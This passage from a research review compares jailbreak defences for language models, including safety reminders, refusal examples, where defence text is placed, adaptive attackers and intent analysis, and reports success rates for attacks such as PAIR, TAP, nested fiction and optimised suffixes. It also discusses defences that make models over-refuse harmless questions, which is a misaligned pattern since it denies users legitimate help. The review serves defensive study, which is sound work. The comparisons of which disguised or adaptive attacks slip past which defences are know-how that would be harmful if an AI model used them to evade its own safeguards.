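Takemoto tentatively suggests that hand-written jailbreaks contain distinctive text that sets up the attack, which a model can easily recognise when given a reminder. Rewritten questions contain much less of this text. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that Llama's harm signal was negative for requests rewritten by PAIR. If a model represents a request as harmless, an instruction to avoid harm gives it no reason to refuse.

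But Takemoto inferred this from success rates alone, and the difference could have another cause. The hand-written jailbreaks were fixed texts, whereas a rewriting program keeps changing a request until it works. If the program ran against the defended model, it could have searched for wordings that got past the reminder. The reduction would then be small both because the attacker could adapt and because the wording was innocent. A fairer test would be to take rewritten questions that had worked on the undefended model and send them again unchanged, with the reminder added.

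Counting an attack as successful if any of 25 attempts works can also hide much of a defence's effect. Suppose a reminder halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 falls only from 93% to 72%. Hand-written jailbreaks had nearly as many attempts, so this way of counting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it makes the reminder look weaker than it would against a user who tries once.

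Many of the questions were also quite mild. They included requests for legal opinions and share tips, which OpenAI restricted but few people would call harmful. GPT-3.5 answered 86.7% of the legal questions when asked directly. A reminder to avoid harm gives a model little reason to refuse such questions, so the 67.2% is a poor estimate of how often rewriting gets dangerous answers despite a reminder. Comparing the two kinds of jailbreak is more useful, because both used the same questions.

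### Newer comparisons

Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences, including several kinds of defence prompt, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They applied nine attacks to the first 50 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. They used GPT-5-mini, with manual checks, to judge the answers, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave meaningful help, such as specific methods or working code. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless questions from XSTest, counting partial refusals as well as full ones.

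The table gives their results for four kinds of defence prompt, both as an average over all nine attacks and for each of three attacks that disguise a request in ordinary language. TAP is a relative of PAIR that tries several lines of rewording and drops the weaker ones.

| Defence prompt | Average success, nine attacks | PAIR | TAP | Nested fiction | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
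| None | 34.00% | 22% | 40% | 42% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 6.44% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 22.0% |
| Safety-first instruction | 6.22% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 17.6% |
| Refusal examples | 20.22% | 20% | 24% | 16% | 7.2% |
| Machine-optimised prompt | 10.00% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 57.2% |

The undefended model gave a forbidden answer in 153 of 450 cases. It did so in 29 cases with the reminder and 28 with the safety-first instruction, a difference too small to favour either. The figures for individual attacks are even less precise because each is based on 50 requests. For example, one of the other defences, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, appeared to raise PAIR's success rate from 22% to 28%.

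With the reminder, the model wholly or partly refused 55 of the 250 harmless questions (22%), up from 20 (8%) without it. The increase was much smaller in Qwen3.5 4B, from 2.4% to 4.8%, so a developer can't assume that a reminder will increase refusals by the same amount on every model.

Refusal examples slightly reduced over-refusal in Llama but raised it in Qwen from 2.4% to 7.6%, a larger rise than the reminder caused. Their protection in Llama was patchy. They cut the success rate of an attack that uses ciphers from 40% to zero, but AutoDAN, a search method that produces readable jailbreaks, still succeeded in 66% of attempts, and an attack that hides the request in code succeeded in 46%. A model probably learns little about disguised requests from reading a few refusals of plain harmful ones.

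The machine-optimised prompt did worst overall on Llama once refusals of harmless questions are counted. It made the model refuse more than half of them, yet the model still answered 6.5% of XSTest's openly harmful questions, compared with 2.5% when it had no defence. Optimisation had worked better for Xie and colleagues, who had ChatGPT draft five reminders and GPT-4 criticise and revise them. They tried the drafts on 370 training cases, built from jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the main test. Every version lowered the attacks' success rate on ChatGPT, and the optimised one worked best. But a program can only optimise against the attacks in its training set. If those attacks all give the model a lawless persona, the process does not select for wording that helps with an innocent-sounding question.

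The results for PAIR and TAP are more encouraging than Takemoto's. With the reminder, PAIR's successes fell from 11 requests to 3 and TAP's from 20 to 3. The studies used different models, questions and judges, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Mia and colleagues used plainly harmful requests and a stricter standard for success, which makes their result the better guide to how well a reminder prevents dangerous answers, though Takemoto's sample was nearly eight times as large. Together, the studies suggest that a reminder can stop some rewritten requests, but they don't show how many it would stop in a current large model. None of the nine attacks consists simply of a user claiming not to know better.

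The safety-first instruction did much worse in *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), which tested it against 22 attacks on 33 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance), the average score for the models' answers fell only from 6.65 to 5.98.

That average hides a strange change in the answers:

| Score for harmful requests | No defence | Safety-first instruction |
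| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 (refusal or almost no help) | 6.1% | 31.9% |
| 3 to 7 (partial help) | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| 8 to 10 (nearly full compliance) | 49.8% | 54.8% |

The instruction produced far more refusals and removed most of the partial answers, but it slightly increased the share of the most harmful answers. The models also became less useful. Their average score on everyday Quora questions fell from 8.62 to 5.70, where 10 means a full and direct answer.

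Reš and colleagues compared the instruction with their own defence, which inserts punctuation into the user's message, so they had an interest in the result. They checked their judge model against five human raters, but the raters often disagreed with one another. The wide range of models may explain part of the difference from Mia and colleagues, whose result for this instruction comes from one model. Some of the 33 models have as few as half a billion parameters, and models that small may follow an extra instruction badly. A developer would have to test a defence prompt on the model that will use it.

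Results from a plain chatbot may not apply to an agent, a system that plans a task and uses tools over several steps. Mia and colleagues also attacked an agent by manipulating its planning. The share of unsafe plans was 91.49% without a reminder and 89.36% with one, while the share of unsafe final answers was 11.54% either way. In another test, they used a program that evolves its own jailbreak prompts, and the reminder lowered its success rate from 25.00% to 19.23%. These two percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, which would make the difference only three tasks.

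Diffusion language models are a newer type of model that fills in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) jailbroke four of them, with success rates of 61.3% to 76.5% on a standard set of harmful requests.

### Combining refusal examples with other instructions

Developers often add example conversations to a system prompt that already describes the assistant's role or task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, report that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions. Their data support the weakening effect better than the strengthening effect.

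Wang and colleagues tested a role instruction, which describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and a task instruction, which says that its task is to give helpful, accurate and safe answers. Both also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. They tried each instruction alone, with three examples of refusals, or with three harmless exchanges about things like the capital of France. They used the 520 requests in AdvBench with six jailbreaks, including "Do Anything Now", and a safeguard model judged whether each answer was safe.

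Both instructions worked well on their own. Across five models, the share of unsafe answers averaged about 24.5% with no defence, 5.1% with the role instruction and 8.9% with the task instruction. The next table gives the share of safe answers before and after adding refusal examples.

| Model | Role alone | Role and refusals | Task alone | Task and refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
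| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that refusal examples produce an average gain of 2.2 points with the role instruction and an average loss of 8.7 points with the task instruction. The first average leaves out the model in the last row, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the second includes it. Averaged over all five models, refusal examples make the role instruction 0.9 points worse. Harmless examples improve it by 0.1 points, which is effectively no change.

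The loss for task instructions is still about 6.9 points without the reasoning model, but it is less consistent on other sets of requests. Across all four sets that Wang and colleagues used, refusal examples lowered the safety of the task instruction by an average of 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

The largest drop in the study came when Wang and colleagues added harmless examples to the task instruction, and Qwen 7B's share of safe answers fell from 96.5% to 75.3%. Examples that a developer might include only to show the desired style can therefore weaken a safety instruction. The effect varies by model, and the same examples raised Qwen3 8B's share of safe answers by 4.7 points.

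Wang and colleagues explain the loss as a dilution of attention. They argue that when an instruction of L tokens is accompanied by E tokens of examples, its share of the model's attention falls roughly in proportion to L / (L + E). A 30-token instruction followed by 120 tokens of examples would keep about a fifth. For role instructions, they argue that safe examples strengthen the model's identity as a safe assistant, and that this outweighs any dilution.

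This explanation isn't convincing. Both instructions come at the start of the system prompt and are about the same length, so examples should dilute them equally. Both also contain an order to refuse, which makes them too similar to support a sharp distinction between identity and task. And if examples of safe behaviour reinforced the role, they should have helped the reasoning model too, but they did the most damage there. Many current models reason before answering, so the reasoning model's row may matter more than the rest of the table, although it describes a single small model.

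Most of the jailbreaks in this study were also overt, using personas, commands not to refuse, or demands that the model begin its reply agreeably. Refusal examples might do even less against an innocent framing, because an example in which the assistant declines to say who forged the will looks nothing like a request to proofread a newsletter.

### What the attacker knows

How well a defence prompt works also depends on what the attacker knows about it. Reš and colleagues distinguish three levels. A defence-unaware attacker writes a jailbreak for a model with no defence. A defence-aware attacker knows that some defence is present but not what it says. A rule-aware attacker knows exactly how the defence works and can design the jailbreak around it. Defence-aware and rule-aware attackers are both adaptive, but rule-aware attackers have a much easier job.

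At the film club, a member who didn't know about the defence would send the summary check unchanged. A member who suspected a defence might try several versions and avoid the word "ending". If he knew that the defence prompt told the assistant not to say who forged the will, he could ask whose arrest the publicity photo shows.

An attacker can easily reach the third level if the developer has copied a published defence. The 2023 self-reminder paper includes the prompt's wording, and Takemoto used it unchanged. Writing a private version makes the attacker's work harder, but only until someone gets the model to repeat it.

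Most researchers test only the lowest level, an attacker unaware of the defence. Reš and colleagues say they measured only this attacker and claim no robustness against the others. Xie and colleagues did write two adaptive attacks, telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder generally still worked, although success varied with the wording. But two hand-written attempts are a weak test, and both attacks explicitly mentioned instructions to ignore, which an ignorance-style prompt would not do.

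### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, show how misleading it can be to test a defence against attackers who are unaware of it. They separate defining which outputs are forbidden from enforcing that definition. If a safeguard fails on a question about weapons, it can be hard to tell which part went wrong. They therefore chose an unambiguous definition, under which an output is forbidden only if it contains the word "purple".

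Kim and colleagues used three open models with 7 billion parameters each and questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. At first, the models avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers. The researchers then trained them on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers until they avoided it every time on 285 new questions.

Next they added a defence prompt made of refusal examples, in which the assistant declines to answer four questions about purple. They first attacked the models with optimised suffixes found by a search without these examples, as if the attacker did not know about the defence. Where the defence held, they ran the search again with the examples included. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the word "purple".

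| Model | Ordinary questions | Suffix from an unaware attacker | Best adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

With Vicuna, a researcher who had stopped after the second test would have reported a perfect defence. The suffix failed in that test only because the program had searched for it under other conditions, and a new search brought the defence down to 6.7%.

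Two other defences failed in the same way. One had ChatGPT paraphrase each question before it reached the model, and the other was a filter that rejected improbable text. Both stopped at least 99.6% of the original suffixes on every model. After Kim and colleagues adapted the attacks, paraphrasing stopped between 10.2% and 37.5% of them, and the filter stopped between 0% and 24.2%.

These attackers had far more power than someone typing into a chatbot, because they could see the models' weights and run thousands of trials. Their suffixes were also gibberish. The percentages therefore can't predict how often an innocent wording would get past a reminder, but they do show that a defence can score well against fixed prompts and still give almost no protection against someone who adapts to it.

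An adaptive test for innocent framings would not need access to the model's weights or adversarial suffixes. The film club could show its defence prompt to a few inventive members, give each the same number of attempts, and count how many learned who forged the will. It would also have to run the same test with the same members without the defence prompt, because some of them would succeed anyway. None of the researchers who tested the defence prompts described here ran an equivalent test with disguised requests.

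The Purple Problem can be solved simply by checking each answer and blocking it if it contains the word "purple". Kim and colleagues point out that this enforces the definition perfectly, whatever the user wrote. It works because the definition is exact. The club could block every answer containing the lawyer's name, but the assistant might still refer to "the man who reads the will". Real harm is harder to define, and automated filters for it can also block many harmless answers. When Kim and colleagues used the harm classifier from a standard jailbreak benchmark as a filter, it blocked 64.3% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

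## Does a defence prompt work better before or after the user's query?

The published comparisons disagree. Xie and colleagues found that a reminder protected GPT-3.5 better before the user's message than after it, and best when placed both before and after. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about half as many attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded with a defence prompt after the message as with one before it. Neither study tested innocent framings, and both changed the prompt's wording along with its position.

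The way language models process text suggests that the better position depends on how the query disguises its harm. A defence prompt may help more before the query if the model would otherwise miss the harm, and after it if the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. No known study has tested this prediction.

### Five places for the same sentence

Suppose the film club has written one sentence telling its assistant not to reveal who forged the will. It could put that sentence in any of these places:

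| Position | Where the sentence goes |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt | At the start of the conversation, in the developer's part |
| Before the query | At the top of the member's message, above what he typed |
| After the query | At the bottom of the member's message, below what he typed |
| Both sides | Above and below what he typed |
| Inside the reasoning | Among the notes that some models write before they answer |

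In a short exchange, only a few template tokens separate the system prompt from the top of the member's message. The two positions differ mainly in message role, the speaker that the chat template assigns the text to. In a long conversation they are further apart, because the system prompt stays at the top while the club can add its sentence to every new message. A sentence placed after the member's first message also comes before his second, so "before" and "after" are only clear-cut for a single message.

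### What causal attention predicts

Most chatbots use causal attention, which means that each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but never on later ones. Let q1 to qi be the first i tokens of the query, and B a defence prompt placed before it. At any layer, the hidden state of the query's i-th token is some function f of the text so far:

no defence prompt: h(i) = f(q1, ..., qi)

defence prompt before the query: h(i) = f(B, q1, ..., qi)

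defence prompt after the query: h(i) = f(q1, ..., qi)

The first and last lines are identical, so a defence prompt after the query can't change any hidden state within it, including the last one, where Zhao and colleagues measured whether a model had registered harm. Putting the defence prompt before the query can change all of these states, though not necessarily for the better.

In the summary check, the member's text names the gardener as the forger. If the club's rule comes before that text, the model can use it when processing the token for "gardener", and may represent that sentence as related to the secret. The model has already processed the whole summary as ordinary proofreading if the rule comes last.

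A rule placed after the query could still work. Its tokens can attend to the entire query, so the model might recognise the harm at that point. But it would have to use hidden states for the query that it computed before it processed the rule, because causal attention prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

A defence prompt placed after the query has the advantage of being closer to the answer, at the stage where refusal seems to form. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by strengthening the signal of harm at the start of the answer, and a sentence placed just before the answer might have a similar effect. But the defence prompt doesn't have to be near the answer, because the model can also draw directly on the system prompt while generating it.

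| Fault in the model | Film club example | Position the argument favours | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition failure | Summary check | Before the query | The rule can change how the model represents the query |
| Refusal suppression | Avoidance question | After the query | The rule comes where refusal forms |

The prediction could easily be wrong. A capable model may connect a rule with the query just as well when the rule comes after it. If the early prompt is only a reminder to be responsible, it may also change the query's hidden states without making the model more likely to connect proofreading with the secret.

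### What happens without the template tokens

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the tokens after a query affect refusal. They gave three models plain harmful requests from AdvBench, first with the normal chat template and then without the template tokens between the request and the answer.

| Model | Refused with the tokens | Refused without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
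| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

When the turn markers were missing, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 didn't refuse rose from 4.0% to 41.1%. These markers contain no safety advice, so their effect must come from training, in which the models learned to refuse where the markers appear. This supports the idea that refusal depends partly on what happens after the query.

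The experiment doesn't show that a defence prompt there would help, because it didn't include one. Removing tokens that a model has always seen in training is also very different from adding a sentence it has never seen. Without the usual markers, a model might continue the user's text instead of replying to it. Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by looking for standard phrases, so they would have counted such a continuation as a failure to refuse.

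Without the tokens, all three models still refused most of the requests. The requests were plain, so the experiment can't show whether these tokens matter more or less when a request looks innocent.

### Two direct comparisons

Xie and colleagues compared their two-sided reminder with versions that came only before or only after the query, using GPT-3.5 and the persona jailbreaks from their main test. The two-sided version worked best and the after-query version worst. They present the results in a chart without exact percentages.

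They suggest that text at the start defines the context better because many training prompts open by telling the model who it is. That is plausible, but dropping either half of their reminder changes its length and wording as well as its position. The half before the query has 24 words and includes an instruction to answer the query responsibly, while the half after it has 15 words and only repeats the general point. The two-sided version may also have worked best because it has more text.

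The scoring method adds a smaller complication. According to *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, which accompanied a preprint of the study, each harmful instruction ended with a request that the answer include a marker word. This made successful attacks easier to spot, but it also put an extra instruction close to any text that followed the query. The request made little difference to the full reminder, which let through 19.6% of a sample of attacks with the request and 22.0% without it.

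Xiong and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on Llama 2 7B. They wrote three drafts for use before the query and three for use after it, and improved each with an automated search. A language model rewrote the draft into many candidates. The search then scored the candidates, kept the best, and varied them by substituting synonyms and swapping sentences. The score was:

score = α × log P(refusal, given a jailbreak and the defence prompt) + β × log P(usual answer, given a harmless request and the defence prompt)

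P is the probability the model assigns to that response, and the weights α and β set the balance between safety and usefulness. Xiong and colleagues then attacked the model with optimised suffixes. The unaware attacker searched for suffixes on the undefended model, while the adaptive attacker searched with the defence prompt in place.

| Draft | Before the query, unaware attacker | After the query, unaware attacker | Before the query, adaptive attacker | After the query, adaptive attacker |
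| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 17% | 5% | 54% | 19% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 59% | 15% |
| Average | 13% | 6% | 57% | 15% |

Against the unaware attacker, the difference between positions was small enough that the best draft before the query beat the worst one after it. But every draft after the query did far better against the adaptive attacker than any draft before it, which is the strongest evidence of a placement effect in any of these studies.

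The advantage of placing the defence prompt after the query may be specific to this attack, which puts an optimised suffix at the end of the user's message. When the defence prompt comes first, the suffix is the last text the model processes before the template tokens and the answer, and the suffix tokens can attend to the defence prompt. When the defence prompt comes last, it separates the suffix from the answer, and the suffix tokens can't attend to it. A polite request to proofread a newsletter has no such suffix, so the advantage might disappear.

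The wording the search produced is another reason for caution. For Llama 2, the best text to put after the query was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It contains no reference to harm, yet it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%. It might disrupt the attacks by separating them from the answer, or its odd phrasing might trigger refusals in this model. Either way, nothing in it would help the assistant see that correcting a plot summary gives away the ending.

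Xiong and colleagues also tested a defence prompt placed after the query on Mistral 7B, against the rewording attacks PAIR and TAP, which are closer to an innocent framing. Both attacks succeeded every time on the undefended model. With the defence prompt, they succeeded 4% and 2% of the time if the attacker was unaware of it, but about 84% of the time if the attacker adapted to it. Against the self-reminder and an ordinary safety system prompt, both adaptive attacks succeeded every time. Putting the text last may have helped a little, but the protection was far weaker than Llama 2 had against optimised suffixes.

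### Optimised prefixes and suffixes

Two well-known methods use optimisation to find the defence text. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, optimise a prefix that goes before the query. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, optimise a 20-token suffix that goes after it.

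Both methods replace tokens one at a time. The program estimates which replacements would most improve the defence, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the best. Each method also simulates an attacker during the search, so that the text doesn't become good only at stopping attacks that ignore it. Robust Prompt Optimization chooses its suffix s to minimise:

loss = −log P(refusal, given the jailbroken request and s)

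Every so often, the search switches each request to the jailbreak that currently makes a forbidden answer most likely with the suffix s in place, so it works on the attacks that s is worst at stopping.

It would be natural to compare the two methods to find out which position is better, but they differ in too many other ways:

| | Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Robust Prompt Optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
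| Position | Before the query | After the query |
| Attacks used in the search | Optimised suffixes | Optimised suffixes, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks |
| Harmless requests used in the search | Yes, to keep ordinary answers unchanged | No |

Mo and colleagues report that their prefix had the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they tested on open models. This shows that a prefix can work well, but not that the same prompt would work less well after the query.

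Zhou and colleagues report large gains for their suffix on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, where it cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. The gains on GPT-4 were much smaller on HarmBench, a larger and more varied set:

| Attack on GPT-4 | No defence | With the suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised suffixes | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| PAIR | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 37.6% | 35.8% |
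| Persuasion prompts | 11.6% | 10.9% |

The suffix prevented 60% of the otherwise successful attacks that used gibberish strings, but only 5% to 8% of those that used reworded or persuasive requests. Zhou and colleagues attributed the weaker results on HarmBench to unfamiliar attacks and kinds of harm. But the search had used PAIR, so unfamiliarity with the attack can't explain that result. It's more likely that the requests differed, or that the benchmarks ran and scored the attack differently. The HarmBench figures are discouraging for defence against innocent framings.

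Results for a single position also vary a great deal with the wording. Xiong and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with suffixes adapted to the defence in place. The attack succeeded 12% of the time against their own best defence prompt and 92% of the time against the one from Robust Prompt Optimization, although both came after the query. That difference is bigger than the one they found between positions. Zhou and colleagues had reported that the Robust Prompt Optimization suffix completely stopped a similar adaptive attack on the same model. The two groups evidently didn't run or score the attack in the same way, since it succeeded against the undefended model 55% of the time in one study and 2% in the other.

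Placing a defence prompt after the query also has a practical drawback. When Zhou and colleagues added their suffix to harmless requests, the model sometimes mentioned it in the answer, mostly when the request was short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer queries, because strong attacks tend to be long. But the disguised-intent prompts that Yu and colleagues collected were far shorter than the average jailbreak, so a length rule could leave innocent framings without any defence prompt.

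### Models that attend in both directions

The argument from causal attention doesn't apply to diffusion language models, in which each token can attend to later ones, so text after the query can change how these models represent the query.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested the Robust Prompt Optimization suffix and the self-reminder on three such models while evaluating their own detector. On LLaDA 8B, nine attacks succeeded on average 63.3% of the time with no defence, 43.5% with the suffix and 28.4% with the reminder. Two of the attacks resemble innocent framings. One puts the request in the past tense, so that it sounds like a question about history, and the other nests it in a harmless-looking context.

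| Attack on LLaDA 8B | No defence | Suffix | Self-reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past tense | 50.3% | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmless-looking context | 100.0% | 72.2% | 50.6% |

The reminder beat the suffix on all nine attacks on this model, and it also caused fewer refusals of harmless XSTest questions (20.6% compared with 28.3%). The two texts differ in wording, length and position, and any of these could explain the gap. Causal attention can't explain it, because the model doesn't use it. On Dream 7B, another of the models, the suffix did better than the reminder against PAIR (1.1% compared with 6.1%) but worse against the harmless-looking context (16.1% compared with 8.9%), so the ranking depends on the model and the attack.

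### Reminders inside the reasoning

Developers can also put a reminder inside the reasoning of models that write it out. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, call their version SafeRemind. They first sorted the paragraphs that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote while reasoning about harmful requests. About 15% of the paragraphs questioned whether the request was acceptable when the final answer was safe, compared with about 4% when it was unsafe.

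SafeRemind adds such a question if the model doesn't supply one in time. At the end of each paragraph, it measures how certain the model is about the next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum covers every possible next token, and p is the probability of each. H is about 0.33 if the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, and about 0.69 if it gives each 50%. When H falls below 0.5, the program inserts a fixed passage containing a question about whether the request could be harmful, a list of kinds of harm, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough. It does this at most once, and the model then continues its reasoning.

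Kim, Jin and colleagues also tried putting a reminder in the same place every time. The table shows what share of answers to 100 plain harmful requests Llama Guard 3 judged safe, what share of harmless XSTest questions were refused, and what share of maths problems were solved.

| Position of the reminder | Safe answers | Over-refusal | Maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
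| In the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| In the reasoning, always | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, when entropy is low | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Of these places for a reminder, the prompt protected the model least and reduced its maths ability most. It also caused more over-refusal than every alternative except a constant reminder in the reasoning. Reminding the model only at selected moments gave up some safety but preserved nearly all of its maths ability. The model still refused more than four times as many harmless questions as it did with no defence. The comparison treats the prompt as a single position, so it can't show whether defence text should go before or after the query.

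The case for inserting the reminder when entropy is low is weaker. Kim, Jin and colleagues argue that low entropy marks the point where the model's course is set and a prompt is needed to change it. But inserting the reminder when entropy was above 0.5 produced equally safe answers (90.0%), with somewhat more over-refusal (24.4%). Inserting it when entropy was above 1.0 produced 86.0% safe answers and 18.4% over-refusal, hardly worse than the version they recommend.

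A reminder in the reasoning comes after the query, so under causal attention it can't change how the model represented the query. But when the model processes the reminder, it can also use whatever it has written since the query. In the summary check, the assistant might note in its reasoning that the forger was really the lawyer, and a reminder just after that note would come when the secret had already been stated. A reminder in the reasoning could therefore be better at catching a disguised request than one at the end of the query, as long as the model states the problem before the reminder appears.

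Some indirect evidence supports this. SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers from 68% to 91% on requests reworded by PAIR, and from 62% to 97% on requests nested in fiction. But the answers were judged by Llama Guard 3, which had missed most of the persuasion prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test. Scoring answers is a different task from screening requests, but Llama Guard 3 may well have missed some disguised harm in the answers too. Kim, Jin and colleagues also created the jailbreaks without the reminder in place, so the figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about it.

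When the model wrote its own reminder from the user's query, 68% of its answers to plain harmful requests were safe, compared with 90% for the fixed passage. The study found that the query's harmful intent made these reminders vague. An innocent framing might weaken them further, since the query would give the model no cause for concern.

### A test that would separate placement from wording

To find out what placement does by itself, a researcher would have to move the same text from one position to another and change nothing else. A factorial test, which tries every combination of several factors, could do this for the film club:

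| Factor | Versions to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Placement | Before the query; after the query |
| Wording | General reminder; rule about correcting plot summaries; neutral text about opening times |
| Length | One sentence; the same content in five |
| Message role | Developer; user |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, plus a run with no added text. The neutral text would show whether separating the query from the answer has an effect by itself, as it may have done for Xiong and colleagues. A version with the text on both sides of the query needs its own control, with both copies on the same side, because otherwise an effect of repetition could be mistaken for an effect of placement. The researcher would also need a model whose chat template allows a developer's message after the user's.

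The test should run each combination on the avoidance question, the summary check and a plain question about the ending, with the same number of attempts for each. It should also include harmless versions of the same tasks, such as proofreading a summary that stops at the interval. Otherwise, a text that makes the assistant refuse everything would look like a success.

An average over all the disguises could hide the effect that matters. Suppose the test produced these invented results for one wording:

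| Request | Leaks with the text before the query | Leaks with the text after the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance question | 20% | 10% |
| Summary check | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 25% |

A study that reported only the averages would conclude that placement hardly matters. The better measure is the interaction, meaning how much the effect of placement changes from one disguise to the other:

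interaction = (after − before, summary check) − (after − before, avoidance question) = 20 − (−10) = 30 points

If the causal-attention argument is right, this number will be positive. If it were close to zero in a large test, there would be no reason to choose the position according to the disguise. The test would have to be fairly large because, with 100 films for each figure, a difference between 20% and 10% is only about twice its standard error. On an open model, the researcher could also measure the harm signal at the end of the query. If text before the query reduced leaks without strengthening that signal, the causal-attention explanation would be wrong even if the number were positive.

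## Can a system work out what is really being asked?

A defence prompt tells a model to avoid harm, but the model still has to notice the harm. Some newer defences add a step that tries to identify the underlying goal before the user gets an answer, and this often works. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained three models to state the intent of every request before answering it. The success rate of PAIR, the automated rewording attack, fell from 88–99% to 19–40%. Prompting the same models to state the intent, without extra training, was less reliable, and PAIR still succeeded 89% of the time against one of them.

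A model's draft answer can reveal an attacker's goal more clearly than the request does, because the attacker can reword the request freely but still needs the answer to contain what he wants. Several other recent defences look for signs of disguise instead of the goal, so they are less suited to ignorance-style prompts, which show few such signs.

### From the request to the goal

The system restates the request's underlying goal in plain words, without the framing, and then decides whether to help with it. An accurate restatement makes the decision easier, because models usually judge a plainly stated goal well. None of the three models that Yeo and colleagues tested gave a fully harmful answer to any of 100 undisguised harmful requests.

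The film club's avoidance question is easy to restate. The man wants a list of facts that would spoil the film, including who forged the will. The summary check is harder, because "The user wants mistakes in a plot summary corrected" is accurate but leaves out that a correction would reveal the forger. The assistant has to do much of the proofreading before it can see this. It has to compare the summary with the film, notice that the summary wrongly names the gardener, and recognize that correcting it would mean naming the lawyer.

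"Intent" is a slightly misleading word for what the assistant finds this way. It finds that a full answer would reveal the ending, which is enough to apply the club's rule, even though it can't tell whether the member is trying to learn the ending or really wants his newsletter checked.

### Prompting for the intent

The best-known version of the idea comes from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. It has two stages:

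1. The model receives the request with an instruction to state its essential intention, paying attention to safety, ethics and the law, and not to answer yet.
2. The model receives its own statement, and an instruction to answer the request while keeping to its safety rules.

A shorter version puts both instructions in one message. Zhang and colleagues think the method works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow jailbreak prompts. They suggest improving it by making models better at analysing intentions and safer in general. These two changes correspond to recognition failure and refusal suppression, since the model has to name the harmful goal and then refuse to help with it.

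A model can fail to identify a harmful intention, or identify it and still answer. In an example from Yeo and colleagues, a user asks for hacking instructions and claims they are research for a novel. When prompted to state the user's intention, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the claim about the novel, added that the user cared about ethics and the law, and then gave the instructions. In another example, a Llama model that the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful answers described the intention as harmful and answered anyway.

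### Training a model to state the intent

Yeo and colleagues made the statement of intent part of the model's training. Their method, Intent-FT, starts with 100 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a disguised one. A larger "teacher" model sees both versions and writes out how to get from the disguised request to the plain one. It then adds a safe reply. The model in training sees only the disguised request and learns to produce the rest:

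loss = −log P(statement of intent, then reply | request)

In the film club example, the plain version might be "Who forged the will?" and the disguised version might be the request to check the summary. The teacher would explain that the summary has the gardener as the forger and that correcting it would mean naming the real one, so the request amounts to asking for his name.

The training set also has about 500 harmless requests in the same format, so that the model learns to state the intent of every request. Yeo and colleagues didn't label requests as safe or harmful in these statements because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. When the model is in use, a marker at the end of each request prompts it to begin its response by stating the intent.

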